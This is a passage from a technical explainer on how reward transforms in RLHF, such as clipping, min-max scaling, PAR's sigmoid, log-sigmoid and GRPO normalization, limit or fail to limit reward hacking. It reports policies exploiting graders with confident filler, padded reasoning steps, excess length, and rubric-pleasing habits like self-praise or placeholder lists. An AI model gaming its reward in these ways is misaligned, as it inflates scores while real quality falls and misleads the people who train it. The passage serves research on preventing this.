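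Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. Like standardizing, it is linear at any given moment, so it leaves the ratio of the advantages at 3. The scaled score never exceeds 1, but without a KL penalty this limit hardly helps, because the policy moves toward whichever response scores 1.

When training uses a KL penalty, min-max scaling restrains the policy more tightly after an exploit earns a record score, because each new record widens the score range and the range never narrows. If an exploit reached a score of 100, D's scaled score would drop from 0.6 to 0.06, and the KL penalty would become ten times as strong relative to the raw scores. The differences between honest responses would also become very small compared with the penalty, which slows useful learning. The stronger restraint may explain why min-max scaling held up in Fu and colleagues'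 training runs, while standardizing and clipping to $\mu \pm s$ both failed.

### A clip range that follows the scores

Clipping to $\mu \pm s$ can stop limiting an exploit's score once enough responses use the exploit. In the example, clipping reduces E's score from 10 to 7.63, and E's push falls from 3 times D's to 1.7 times. But E still has the highest score, so the policy produces more responses like it. Suppose three of the next five responses use the exploit, and the scores are 1, 6, 10, 10 and 10. The mean is now 7.4 and the standard deviation 3.56, so the range runs from 3.8 to 11.0. The exploit's score of 10 is inside this range, so clipping no longer reduces it.

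We can work out when this happens in a simple case. Suppose ordinary responses score $m$, exploitative ones score $h$, and a share $p$ of all responses is exploitative. If the running statistics keep up with the policy, the upper limit is

$$\mu + s = m + (h - m)\left[\,p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\right].$$

The bracket is the fraction of the exploit's lead that remains after clipping, capped at 100%. It is 11% when 1% of responses are exploitative, 40% when 10% are, and 68% when 25% are. It reaches 100% when half are, so clipping limits the exploit while it is rare but stops working as it spreads. Ordinary scores vary in practice, which widens the range and makes clipping fail sooner. Slow-moving averages delay the range's drift but don't prevent it. If the policy makes the exploit score even higher, for example by adding more filler, the range rises again.

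A developer can prevent the drift by freezing the mean and standard deviation at their values from the start of training, which keeps the upper end of the range fixed.

### A fixed ceiling and its ties

With a ceiling of 5, responses D and E both score 5, and E's extra points have no effect. The ceiling also helps C, a good response with a score of 3. On the raw scores, E pulls the average up to 4, which gives C an advantage of −1, so training makes C less likely. With the ceiling, the average is 2.8 and C's advantage is +0.2.

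Once a policy always reaches the ceiling, all its responses score the same, all the advantages are zero, and the score no longer influences training. An exploit can therefore raise the policy's average score by at most the ceiling minus its initial average. But the same limit applies to real improvement. The best response in the example gets no more credit than the filler. If the grader's 10 had been accurate, the policy could not have learned that E was better than D.

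Only the KL penalty still affects the relative probabilities of responses that score above the ceiling. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the ratio of E's probability to D's as their ratio under the reference policy times $e^{(r(E) - r(D))/\text{beta}}$.

Suppose the reference policy produces D 20 times as often as E, and beta is 1. With the raw scores, the exponential is $e^4$, or about 55, so the trained policy produces E about 2.7 times as often as D. The ceiling reduces the exponential to 1, so the trained policy still produces D 20 times as often as E.

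The tie is harmless in this case because the reference policy rarely produces the exploit. If the reference policy wrote filler more often than excellent answers, the trained policy would too. Without a KL penalty, the training objective doesn't favour D over E.

Choosing a ceiling is also difficult because reward models have arbitrary zero points. A ceiling of 5 may be strict for one model and have no effect on another. Typical scores from a single reward model can also differ from prompt to prompt. If ordinary responses score around 7 on one prompt and around −2 on another, a ceiling of 5 leaves nothing to learn on the first prompt and rarely applies to the second.

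### Stretching the score in Llama 2

For Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the developers did the opposite of imposing a ceiling. They took the reward model's output $R$, a number between 0 and 1, and trained on

$$\text{whiten}\!\left(\ln \frac{R}{1 - R}\right).$$

The logarithm in this expression is the logit function, the inverse of the sigmoid. It stretches differences near 0 and 1 much more than differences in the middle. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes an increase of 0.41, while one from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes 2.31. The developers chose this expression for stability and to balance the score properly with the KL penalty.

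This transform restores the open-ended scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, and whitening doesn't remove it because whitening only shifts and scales. A policy can therefore always gain by raising the reward model's confidence, even when that confidence is already near certainty, where human comparisons provide the least guidance. The transform doesn't limit exploitation itself, but it is reasonable if something else does, such as the KL penalty.

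### When the policy controls how many scores it gets

Some graders score every step of a solution instead of giving the whole response one score, and then limiting each score may not be enough. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained small models to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and added the scores of a process reward model, which estimates whether each reasoning step is correct. These scores could not exceed 1.

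The policy learned to add steps. In one solution, useful steps that scored 0.93 to 0.98 were followed by an emoji, "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The total score was 146.42. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points, so about 33 pointless steps at 0.15 each would earn as much as solving the problem.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The one they call Clip replaces the score $r_k$ of step $k$ with

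$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. The subtraction is essential. If steps were merely capped at $\eta$, every additional step could still earn up to $\eta$. With the subtraction, steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose points, so adding steps never pays. But ties appear here too: a repeated step that scores above the threshold costs nothing.

The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, $r_k - r_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no reward. For every step but the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score, because the later scores cancel. This sum is the credit the step receives in training, so additional steps can't increase it.

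For example, a solution might have eight steps that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, for a raw total of 5.23. Under Clip with a threshold of 0.9, the five useful steps each receive 0 and the three pointless ones receive −0.70, −0.78 and −0.77, for a total of −2.25. Under Delta the total is 0.98, and adding more pointless steps would not change it.

The next table shows how the different rewards affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Unless noted, the trained models went through the data five times.

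| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Plus raw process scores, after one pass | 11.16% |
| Plus standardized process scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| Plus standardized process scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus Clip and Delta together | 31.44% |

Standardizing only delayed the collapse. This fits the earlier argument that rescaling sets no limit, since any step that scores above the average still earns a positive reward. The KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse either.

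Clip and Delta both made the process reward safe to use, but it then contributed little to accuracy. The best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than a point, and the same was true for four of the other five models in the study. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.42 points lower. Still, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, includes both methods among the ways to keep models from gaming a reward through repetition or excessive length.

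### What tuning the clip range can achieve

*ODIN* (2024) tests reward clipping together with other PPO settings. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on a reward model that favoured long responses. They clipped the scores to the range from $-c$ to $c$ and subtracted the KL penalty afterwards, so the clipping did not weaken the penalty. For PPO, they compared $c = 2$, $c = 4$ and no clipping, combined with different values of beta, the learning rate, the limit on PPO's probability ratio, and the number of responses sampled before each round of updates.

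GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model. Since GPT-4 also tends to favour long responses, the researchers compared settings whose responses had similar average lengths. A setting counted as better only if its responses won more comparisons without being longer.

A suitable clip range improved PPO's results at lengths close to the original model's. Clipping also helped ReMax, which has no critic, but a range as narrow as $c = 1$ could hinder its learning by hiding the differences between good responses. With clipping, the value of beta made little difference at lengths close to the original model's. Without clipping, a larger beta prevented excessive growth in length, but it kept the policy closer to the original model and lowered the policy's win score. Clipping plausibly removed many of the extreme rewards that the KL penalty would otherwise have had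 to counteract.

Without reward clipping, a stricter limit on PPO's probability ratio also helped, adding about 2.5 points on a scale where 50 means parity with the original model. With reward clipping, the results were erratic, and ratio limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. Training on responses from slightly older versions of the policy tended to make responses longer rather than slow exploitation. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

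They got better results by changing the reward model. They gave it two outputs, trained it to put everything related to length into one of them, and then discarded that output. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with this reward model outperformed those trained with the ordinary one, even when the ordinary one was combined with reward clipping, a length penalty and more tuning. This worked because the researchers already knew which error the policy would exploit. The same method failed to stop exploitation in Fu and colleagues' later experiments.

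## Sigmoid and centered rewards

A fixed ceiling creates ties among the highest scores, and the right level differs between reward models and even between prompts. Preference as Reward (PAR), the method that Fu and colleagues recommend, addresses both problems. It subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt from each score, then passes the difference through a sigmoid, which levels off gradually.

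### The reward as a probability of winning

For each prompt, the training program samples a response $y$ from the policy and a response $y_{\text{ref}}$ from the reference policy. The reward model scores both, and the policy trains on

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the centered reward. The whole expression is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the policy's response and the reference response, so the PAR reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response.

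PAR depends only on the difference between a response's score and the reference response's score, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. Suppose ordinary responses score around 7 on one prompt and around −2 on another. The average PAR reward starts at 0.5 on both, because the policy and the reference policy are the same model at the start of training and each is equally likely to win. The reward can't exceed 1, so its average can rise by at most 0.5 during training.

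By default, Fu and colleagues sample ten reference responses and average the ten probabilities. Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging scores because one reference response with an extremely low score can change the average probability by at most 0.1.

### How quickly the incentive fades

The slope of the curve is the extra reward a response earns for one more point of score. For the sigmoid, the slope is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the response's score minus the reference's score. For a raw score, the slope is 1 everywhere. The table also includes the logarithm of the sigmoid, which another method uses.

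| Lead over the reference | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0.993 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | −3.05 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.31 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | −0.05 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.01 | 0.007 |

Under PAR, the incentive to gain another point is strongest when the response scores the same as the reference, which is where training starts. The incentive is about 38 times weaker when the response is 5 points ahead. An exploit that raises the score of an already good response by 4 points therefore adds very little reward.

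The PAR curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. A response 5 points below the reference gains almost no reward from improving by one point, so PAR gives the policy little training signal on prompts where it does very badly.

The choice of reference response matters a lot for any single prompt. In the earlier example of five responses, E scored 10 for confident filler, D deserved its 6, and E's advantage on the raw scores was 3 times D's. If the reference scores 3, PAR reduces this ratio to 1.1. But if the reference scores 6, the same as D, then D earns only 0.5 while E earns 0.98. E's advantage is then 3.5 times D's, which is worse than with no transform. Using all four honest responses as references gives a ratio of 1.5.

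In training, this seems to average out over many prompts. Fu and colleagues found that one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference, worked much worse.

### The log-sigmoid and the saturation argument

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train on the logarithm of the same probability. They derive this choice from a definition of what training should achieve. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. The trained policy should produce responses in proportion to

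$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \times P(\text{good} \mid y)^{1/\text{beta}},$$

so that a response becomes more common the more likely it is to be good. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{u(y)/\text{beta}}$ for a reward $u$, matches this if

$$u(y) = \ln P(\text{good} \mid y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

An example shows why this is better than the raw score. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. People would hardly notice the difference, but the raw scores differ by 2.3 points. With a beta of 1, the best policy for the raw score makes the second response about 10 times as likely, relative to the first, as it is under the reference policy. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, and PAR gives nearly the same result.

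These factors depend on beta. At a beta of 0.01, the raw score gives a factor of about $10^{100}$, and both transforms give about 2.5. Saturation therefore leaves some incentive to prefer the more extreme response, but makes it small enough that a modest KL penalty or the limited length of a training run can keep it under control.

The log-sigmoid never exceeds zero but has no lower limit. When a response scores far below the reference, the slope is close to 1, so the reward falls almost as fast as the raw score. This makes the log-sigmoid better than PAR at pushing the policy to improve its worst responses, but a single terrible response can produce a large negative reward.

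Wang and colleagues wanted a reference that represents a good but achievable response. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained two small predictors for the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assumed a normal distribution. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

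### Adding up several rewards

The logarithm also justifies adding rewards together. Each log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of a probability, so adding the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness corresponds to multiplying the two probabilities. If the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good in both respects, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

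Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, while another does so with probability 0.99 on one and 0.45 on the other. Their raw scores both total 4.39, because the second response's high score on one quality makes up for its low score on the other. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with a beta of 1 the log-sigmoid favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

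The AND is only approximate in practice, because the independence assumption can fail. A person who dislikes a response's tone, for instance, may mark it down on both qualities.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model. They trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps against reward models with 220 million parameters, using several values of beta. They then used a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge to compare the results with the starting model. At every level of KL divergence, policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often than those trained on the raw score. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two known shortcuts. The PaLM 2 judge's agreement helps because the larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the small ones and may share some of their errors.

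When helpfulness and harmlessness were rewarded together, the log-sigmoid sum performed better even at low KL divergence, where there is little exploitation to prevent. The researchers attribute that part of the improvement to the sum acting as a logical AND of the two goals.

Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid left the results unchanged, and applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores made them worse. The first result matches theory, because shifting the reward by a constant does not change the best policy.

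### Centering without a bound

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report clear gains from centering rewards without bounding them. Before training, they sample up to five responses to each prompt from the starting model. During training, they subtract the mean score of those responses from the score of each new response to the same prompt. A response that scores 10 points above that mean gets a reward of 10.

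The researchers also removed a common part of PPO that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. In their runs, this standard deviation kept growing and the rewards shrank until they slowed learning. Instead, they multiplied each contrastive reward by the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards, which restores the original scale. (This factor can be very large early on, when the policy's average lead is still close to zero.)

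They trained Llama 7B. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people decided the cases where it gave no consistent answer. On prompts that test harmlessness, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. On summarization, its margin of wins over losses grew from 3 points with one baseline response to 15 with three and 28 with five. These comparisons used only about 100 prompts per task. On larger samples, an independent reward model scored the contrastive policy higher than ordinary PPO 74.0% of the time for summaries, but only 54.4% for general dialogue and 51.8% for safety prompts.

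Shen and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about a simplified reward that is either 0 or 1. Let $c_0$ be the probability that a bad response receives a 1, and $c_1$ the probability that a good response receives a 0. They show that the expected contrastive reward contains the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$, which is 0.8 if both error rates are 10% and 0.2 if both are 40%. They conclude that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable.

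But the raw reward has the same property. If a policy's responses to a prompt are good with probability $p$, the expected raw reward is

$$p\,(1 - c_1) + (1 - p)\,c_0 = c_0 + (1 - c_0 - c_1)\,p.$$

An increase in $p$ is already multiplied by the same factor. Subtracting a baseline removes only constants such as $c_0$, which don't affect what the policy eventually learns. Centering more likely helps by making learning easier, because the critic no longer has to learn which prompts generally score high, so the advantages are less noisy.

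The experiments also don't show whether centering limits exploitation. Shen and colleagues compared one checkpoint per method, chosen for its high reward on validation prompts, and this comparison doesn't show how real quality would change if training continued.

### PAR against other limits in PPO

Fu and colleagues did track real quality through training. In their main experiment, they first trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, to imitate the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared responses to user requests, which they filtered to about 33,000 examples. A reward model built on the same base model matched about 70% of the recorded preferences in the test set. They then trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.01 or less, and in every run responses also lost 0.01 points for each token beyond 300.

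DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, judged the responses. It compared each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table gives results on two benchmarks after the full pass. The AlpacaEval 2.0 result is the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model. The last column is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. WARM averages the parameters of five reward models into one.

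| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardizing | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping to μ ± s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained on the raw score failed completely. When asked for an outline of a presentation on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens", even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

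The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though its slope at a high lead is almost the same as PAR's. One likely reason is the 85th-percentile reference, which is about one standard deviation above the average reference score, so the incentive fades later. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, a response that leads the average reference by 5 points leads the 85th percentile by only about 3, where the slope is roughly seven times as steep. The KL penalty probably also contributed, since Wang and colleagues used coefficients of at least 0.02 with their helpfulness reward.

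Other runs tested whether high scores were the problem. Quality began to fall once the proxy reward reached about 6 in runs using the raw score, standardizing, clipping or the log-sigmoid, while the proxy reward stayed below that level with PAR and min-max scaling. Fixed ceilings on the score, including one at 5, reduced exploitation, and lower ceilings reduced it more. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped.

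The run with a KL coefficient of 0.1 reached about the same proxy reward as PAR but had a lower win rate throughout, so PAR does more than keep the proxy reward low. The slope of its sigmoid probably explains the difference. The KL penalty restrains the policy on every prompt, while PAR mainly weakens the incentive on prompts where the policy is already far ahead of the reference, so the policy can still improve on the others.

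When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, min-max scaling and WARM failed too. PAR maintained its win rate, which remained the highest of the three. The failure of min-max scaling shows that keeping rewards between 0 and 1 is not enough by itself to prevent grader exploitation.

### Testing the explanation

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for limiting rewards: very high scores stop reflecting quality, and very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict. PAR could work for either reason. A poor critic produces unreliable advantages and overly aggressive updates, and in their runs the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with the raw score.

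They support the second reason with a theorem about the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given token onward. For a discount factor $\gamma$, they prove that under PAR

$$\text{Var}(\text{return}) \le \frac{1}{(1 - \gamma)^2}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.999, for example, the right-hand side is 1,000,000, and it grows without limit as the factor approaches 1. This allows the return a standard deviation of 1,000, when the reward itself is never more than 1. The bound is so loose because it allows for a reward at every token, while PAR gives a single reward at the end of the response. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, reached when it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That simple fact tells us far more than the theorem. (Both statements leave out the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts at every token and which has no such limit.)

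One version of the work also includes a theorem that, among smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1, the sigmoid minimizes the variance of the policy's updates. This can't be right as stated, because the sigmoid multiplied by 0.5 is also smooth and increasing, has values between 0 and 0.5, and gives a quarter of the variance.

A variance of at most 0.25 does make the critic's task easier, but several results suggest that this isn't the main reason for PAR's success:

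- Standardizing also keeps the critic's targets small, with a variance of about 1, and it failed completely.
- Fu and colleagues tried a shifted sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-3(z-3)})$, which has the same range as PAR but is nearly flat at the start and steepest at a lead of 3. It learned more slowly at first, and the policy exploited the reward model later in training. The critic's targets had the same limits as under PAR, so the location of the steep part must matter.
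- The runs already normalized advantages and limited the size of each gradient. The raw score was therefore unlikely to cause enormous updates, though a bad critic could still point them in the wrong direction.
- Policies exploit reward models without a critic, too. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on story writing with a variant of GRPO. The raw score of a Bradley–Terry reward model kept rising, while the policy's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

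The weaker incentive at high leads therefore probably explains most of PAR's benefit, with a steadier critic contributing less. A direct test would train a policy on the raw score while standardizing only the critic's targets, as PopArt does. If quality still collapsed, critic stability could not be the main cause of PAR's benefit. Fu and colleagues tried PAR with GRPO and found it slightly better than the raw score late in training, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that result hard to interpret.

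### Little gain in peak quality

PAR's final win rate was 70.8%, but other runs had similar win rates on the same benchmark at their best checkpoints: 70.5% for the policy trained on the raw score before it collapsed, 70.6% with clipping, and 72.2% with the log-sigmoid. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. It keeps a policy near the peak, which is valuable when a developer has no reliable signal for when to stop training, but a developer with a good judge could get about the same quality by choosing the right checkpoint from an ordinary run.

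This is understandable, because PAR never changes which of two responses scores higher when both are scored against the same references. If the reward model ranks filler above an excellent answer, so does PAR, only by a smaller margin. For the same reason, PAR has no effect on best-of-n with a single reward model or on online DPO, where the reward model only picks the better of two sampled responses.

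To reach a higher peak, training needs new information about the grader's errors. Baldo and colleagues get it from a second language model. Every five training steps, this model examines a sample of responses and their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add a written penalty to a list. A judge then checks every response against the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each match, so a response that scored higher than another can end up scoring lower.

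On the writing benchmark, these penalties raised the peak score from 58.9 to 62.1 and the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. On a benchmark of mental health conversations, they raised the peak from 3.69 to 3.92 and the final score from 3.37 to 3.80. These results can't be compared directly with PAR's because the models and tasks differ. The penalties also take more compute than PAR, because a judge has to read every response.

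PAR's reward also cannot be reliably interpreted as a probability above about 0.8, where Fu and colleagues found that the reward model loses its calibration and its predicted probability no longer matches how often the response wins. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the slope is still 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum. The range from 0.8 to 1 also makes up 40% of the total improvement that PAR can reward, so a policy can still gain substantial reward where the reward model is unreliable. The researchers note that they did not explore upper bounds other than 1. A lower bound would reduce this incentive but bring back ties.

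PAR's results were less consistent on other models and data. With Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback, PAR kept a high win rate through the full pass. With the same model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but exploitation appeared toward the end. PAR had no clear benefit on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models tested. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO is already strong on these data.

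Most of the evidence for PAR comes from a single model judge. A human check covered only 200 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A sample that size can confirm a collapse like the one under the raw score, but not the 4-point difference between PAR and min-max scaling.

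## Why a bounded rubric score can still be exploited

A rubric reward usually lies between 0 and 1 without a transform such as PAR's sigmoid. But as with min-max scaling, a bounded range isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

If the maximum score is 1, a policy that starts at 0.4 can still gain 0.6, and nothing guarantees that the judge awards those points for better responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two examples of poor responses that earn the full reward under rubrics that a language model wrote. All the rubric experiments in this section use GRPO, which can also turn a tiny lead in reward into a large update because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

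### A bonus of 0.01 can count as much as one of 0.5

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt. Seven get the same score, and the eighth scores $b$ higher because of an exploit. The group's mean is then $b/8$ above the common score, so the exploit beats the mean by $7b/8$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,b/8$, and the exploit's advantage is

$$\frac{7b/8}{\sqrt{7}\,b/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

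The size of the bonus cancels. The exploit gets the same push whether it earns an extra 0.5 or an extra 0.01, and each of the other seven responses gets an advantage of −0.38. (Programs that divide by seven instead of eight when computing the variance get 2.47. Many also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only if the score differences are about as tiny.)

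GRPO already limits the advantage of any one response in a group of $G$ to $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is $\sqrt{7}$ for eight responses. Bounding the scores doesn't lower that limit.

GRPO also cancels the effect of dividing a rubric score by the total weight to put it between 0 and 1, as Yang, Guo and colleagues prove in *Rubric Dropout*. If the weights add up to 50, GRPO computes the same advantages whether a perfect response scores 50 or 1.

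The push toward each exploitative response weakens as the exploit spreads. If $k$ of the eight responses use the exploit and the rest tie at a lower score, each exploitative response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$, which is 1.73 when two responses use it, 1 when four do and 0.38 when seven do. But the total push toward the exploit first grows, from 2.65 with one such response to 4 with four, because more responses contribute to it. It then falls, reaching zero only when all eight responses use the exploit.

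### What other score differences change

In a real group, the other responses rarely all tie. The table compares the tied group with a mixed group of eight responses, whose true qualities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and in which one of the responses at 0.5 gets the bonus.

| Bonus | Exploit's advantage, tied group | Exploit's advantage, mixed group | Best honest response's advantage, mixed group | Exploit's advantage without the division, either group |
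|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.08 | 1.78 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 2.65 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.19 | 0.69 | 0.438 |

In the mixed group, the size of the bonus relative to the ordinary spread of scores matters again. That spread is 0.11 here, so a bonus of 0.01 has little effect.

The spread of scores within a group tends to shrink as a policy learns to satisfy most of the rubric. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used average about 30 criteria, so one criterion is worth about 0.033 if the weights are equal. In the mixed group, an undeserved point on one criterion gives an advantage of 0.26. If the eight responses agree on the other 29 criteria, the same point gives an advantage of 2.65, about ten times as much, and the judge's single mistake determines the whole update for that prompt.

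In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues found that late in training, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. Length penalties and other reward terms can still differ between these tied responses. If the program adds those terms before it computes the advantages, GRPO magnifies even small differences.

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A bonus of 0.5 therefore produces an advantage 50 times as large as a bonus of 0.01 does, as the last column of the table shows. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 0.875.

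Small bonuses can still accumulate because each update continues to favour them. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size to recent gradients, so they can partly offset a drop in advantages across all prompts. They don't remove the relevant difference here, which is between prompts with large score gaps and prompts with tiny ones.

### Bonuses of different sizes

These calculations can be checked against results from CHERRL, the test environment in which Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a judge's score. In each run, the bonus rewarded either self-praise, specific words, warm closing phrases or a rigid three-part format. In the main runs the bonus was 0.5, and exploitation began between step 68 and step 478.

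Much of this variation depended on how the rewarded feature related to real success. Wang and colleagues compared the odds that successful and unsuccessful responses contained the feature over the first 60 steps. For specific words and warm phrases, the odds were about equal, and exploitation began by step 116. For self-praise, the odds were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began after step 450. This makes sense because a response that earns the bonus but does the task badly gets a lower honest score, which offsets part of the bonus.

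For two of the biases, the researchers repeated training with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The table shows when the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature first reached each threshold.

| Bonus | Specific words, health questions: 20% | 60% | Steps between | Format, instruction following: 20% | 30% | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 29 | 171 | 311 | 140 |
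| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 18 | 171 | 311 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 169 | 312 | 143 |

Once exploitation of the format bonus began, it spread at virtually the same speed for all three bonus sizes. The specific words spread somewhat more slowly with the smallest bonus, but doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 made no clear difference. A larger bonus did make exploitation start earlier. From the smallest bonus to the largest, onset as the researchers defined it came at steps 133, 91 and 70 for the words and at steps 316, 301 and 262 for the format. Part of that shift may come from how onset was measured, because a response counts as high-scoring at 0.99, and any response that earns a bonus of 1.0 reaches that score however bad it is.

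Wang and colleagues conclude that how hard a feature is to produce determines how fast it spreads. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the specific words every time but the format in only 66% of attempts. Group normalization could also explain why the bonus mattered so little. In the mixed group above, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 increases the exploit's advantage only from 1.76 to 2.51. The two explanations are compatible, and repeating the runs without the division would show how much each contributes.

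### Quality fell while rubric scores kept rising

The bonuses in CHERRL are artificial, but ordinary rubric judges produce the same divergence. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so they used it for the gold score but not for the training reward.

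On the medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same benchmark climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science task, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters also got worse after peaking on both tasks.

A stronger judge can also be biased. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy rose. A bias that grows as the policy changes could produce that pattern, but the responses suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science task every response reached the maximum length.

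Between steps 400 and 600, the average reward on the training prompts was 98.0% for the medical task and 94.8% for the science task. The policy had almost no reward left to gain, yet average gold scores were well below their peaks. This is consistent with GRPO magnifying the last few differences between responses, but the runs don't isolate that effect.

How fast a policy learns to exploit the judge also depends on how accurate the judge is. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one of two judges and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. They measured how often all three panel models rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts.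 With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

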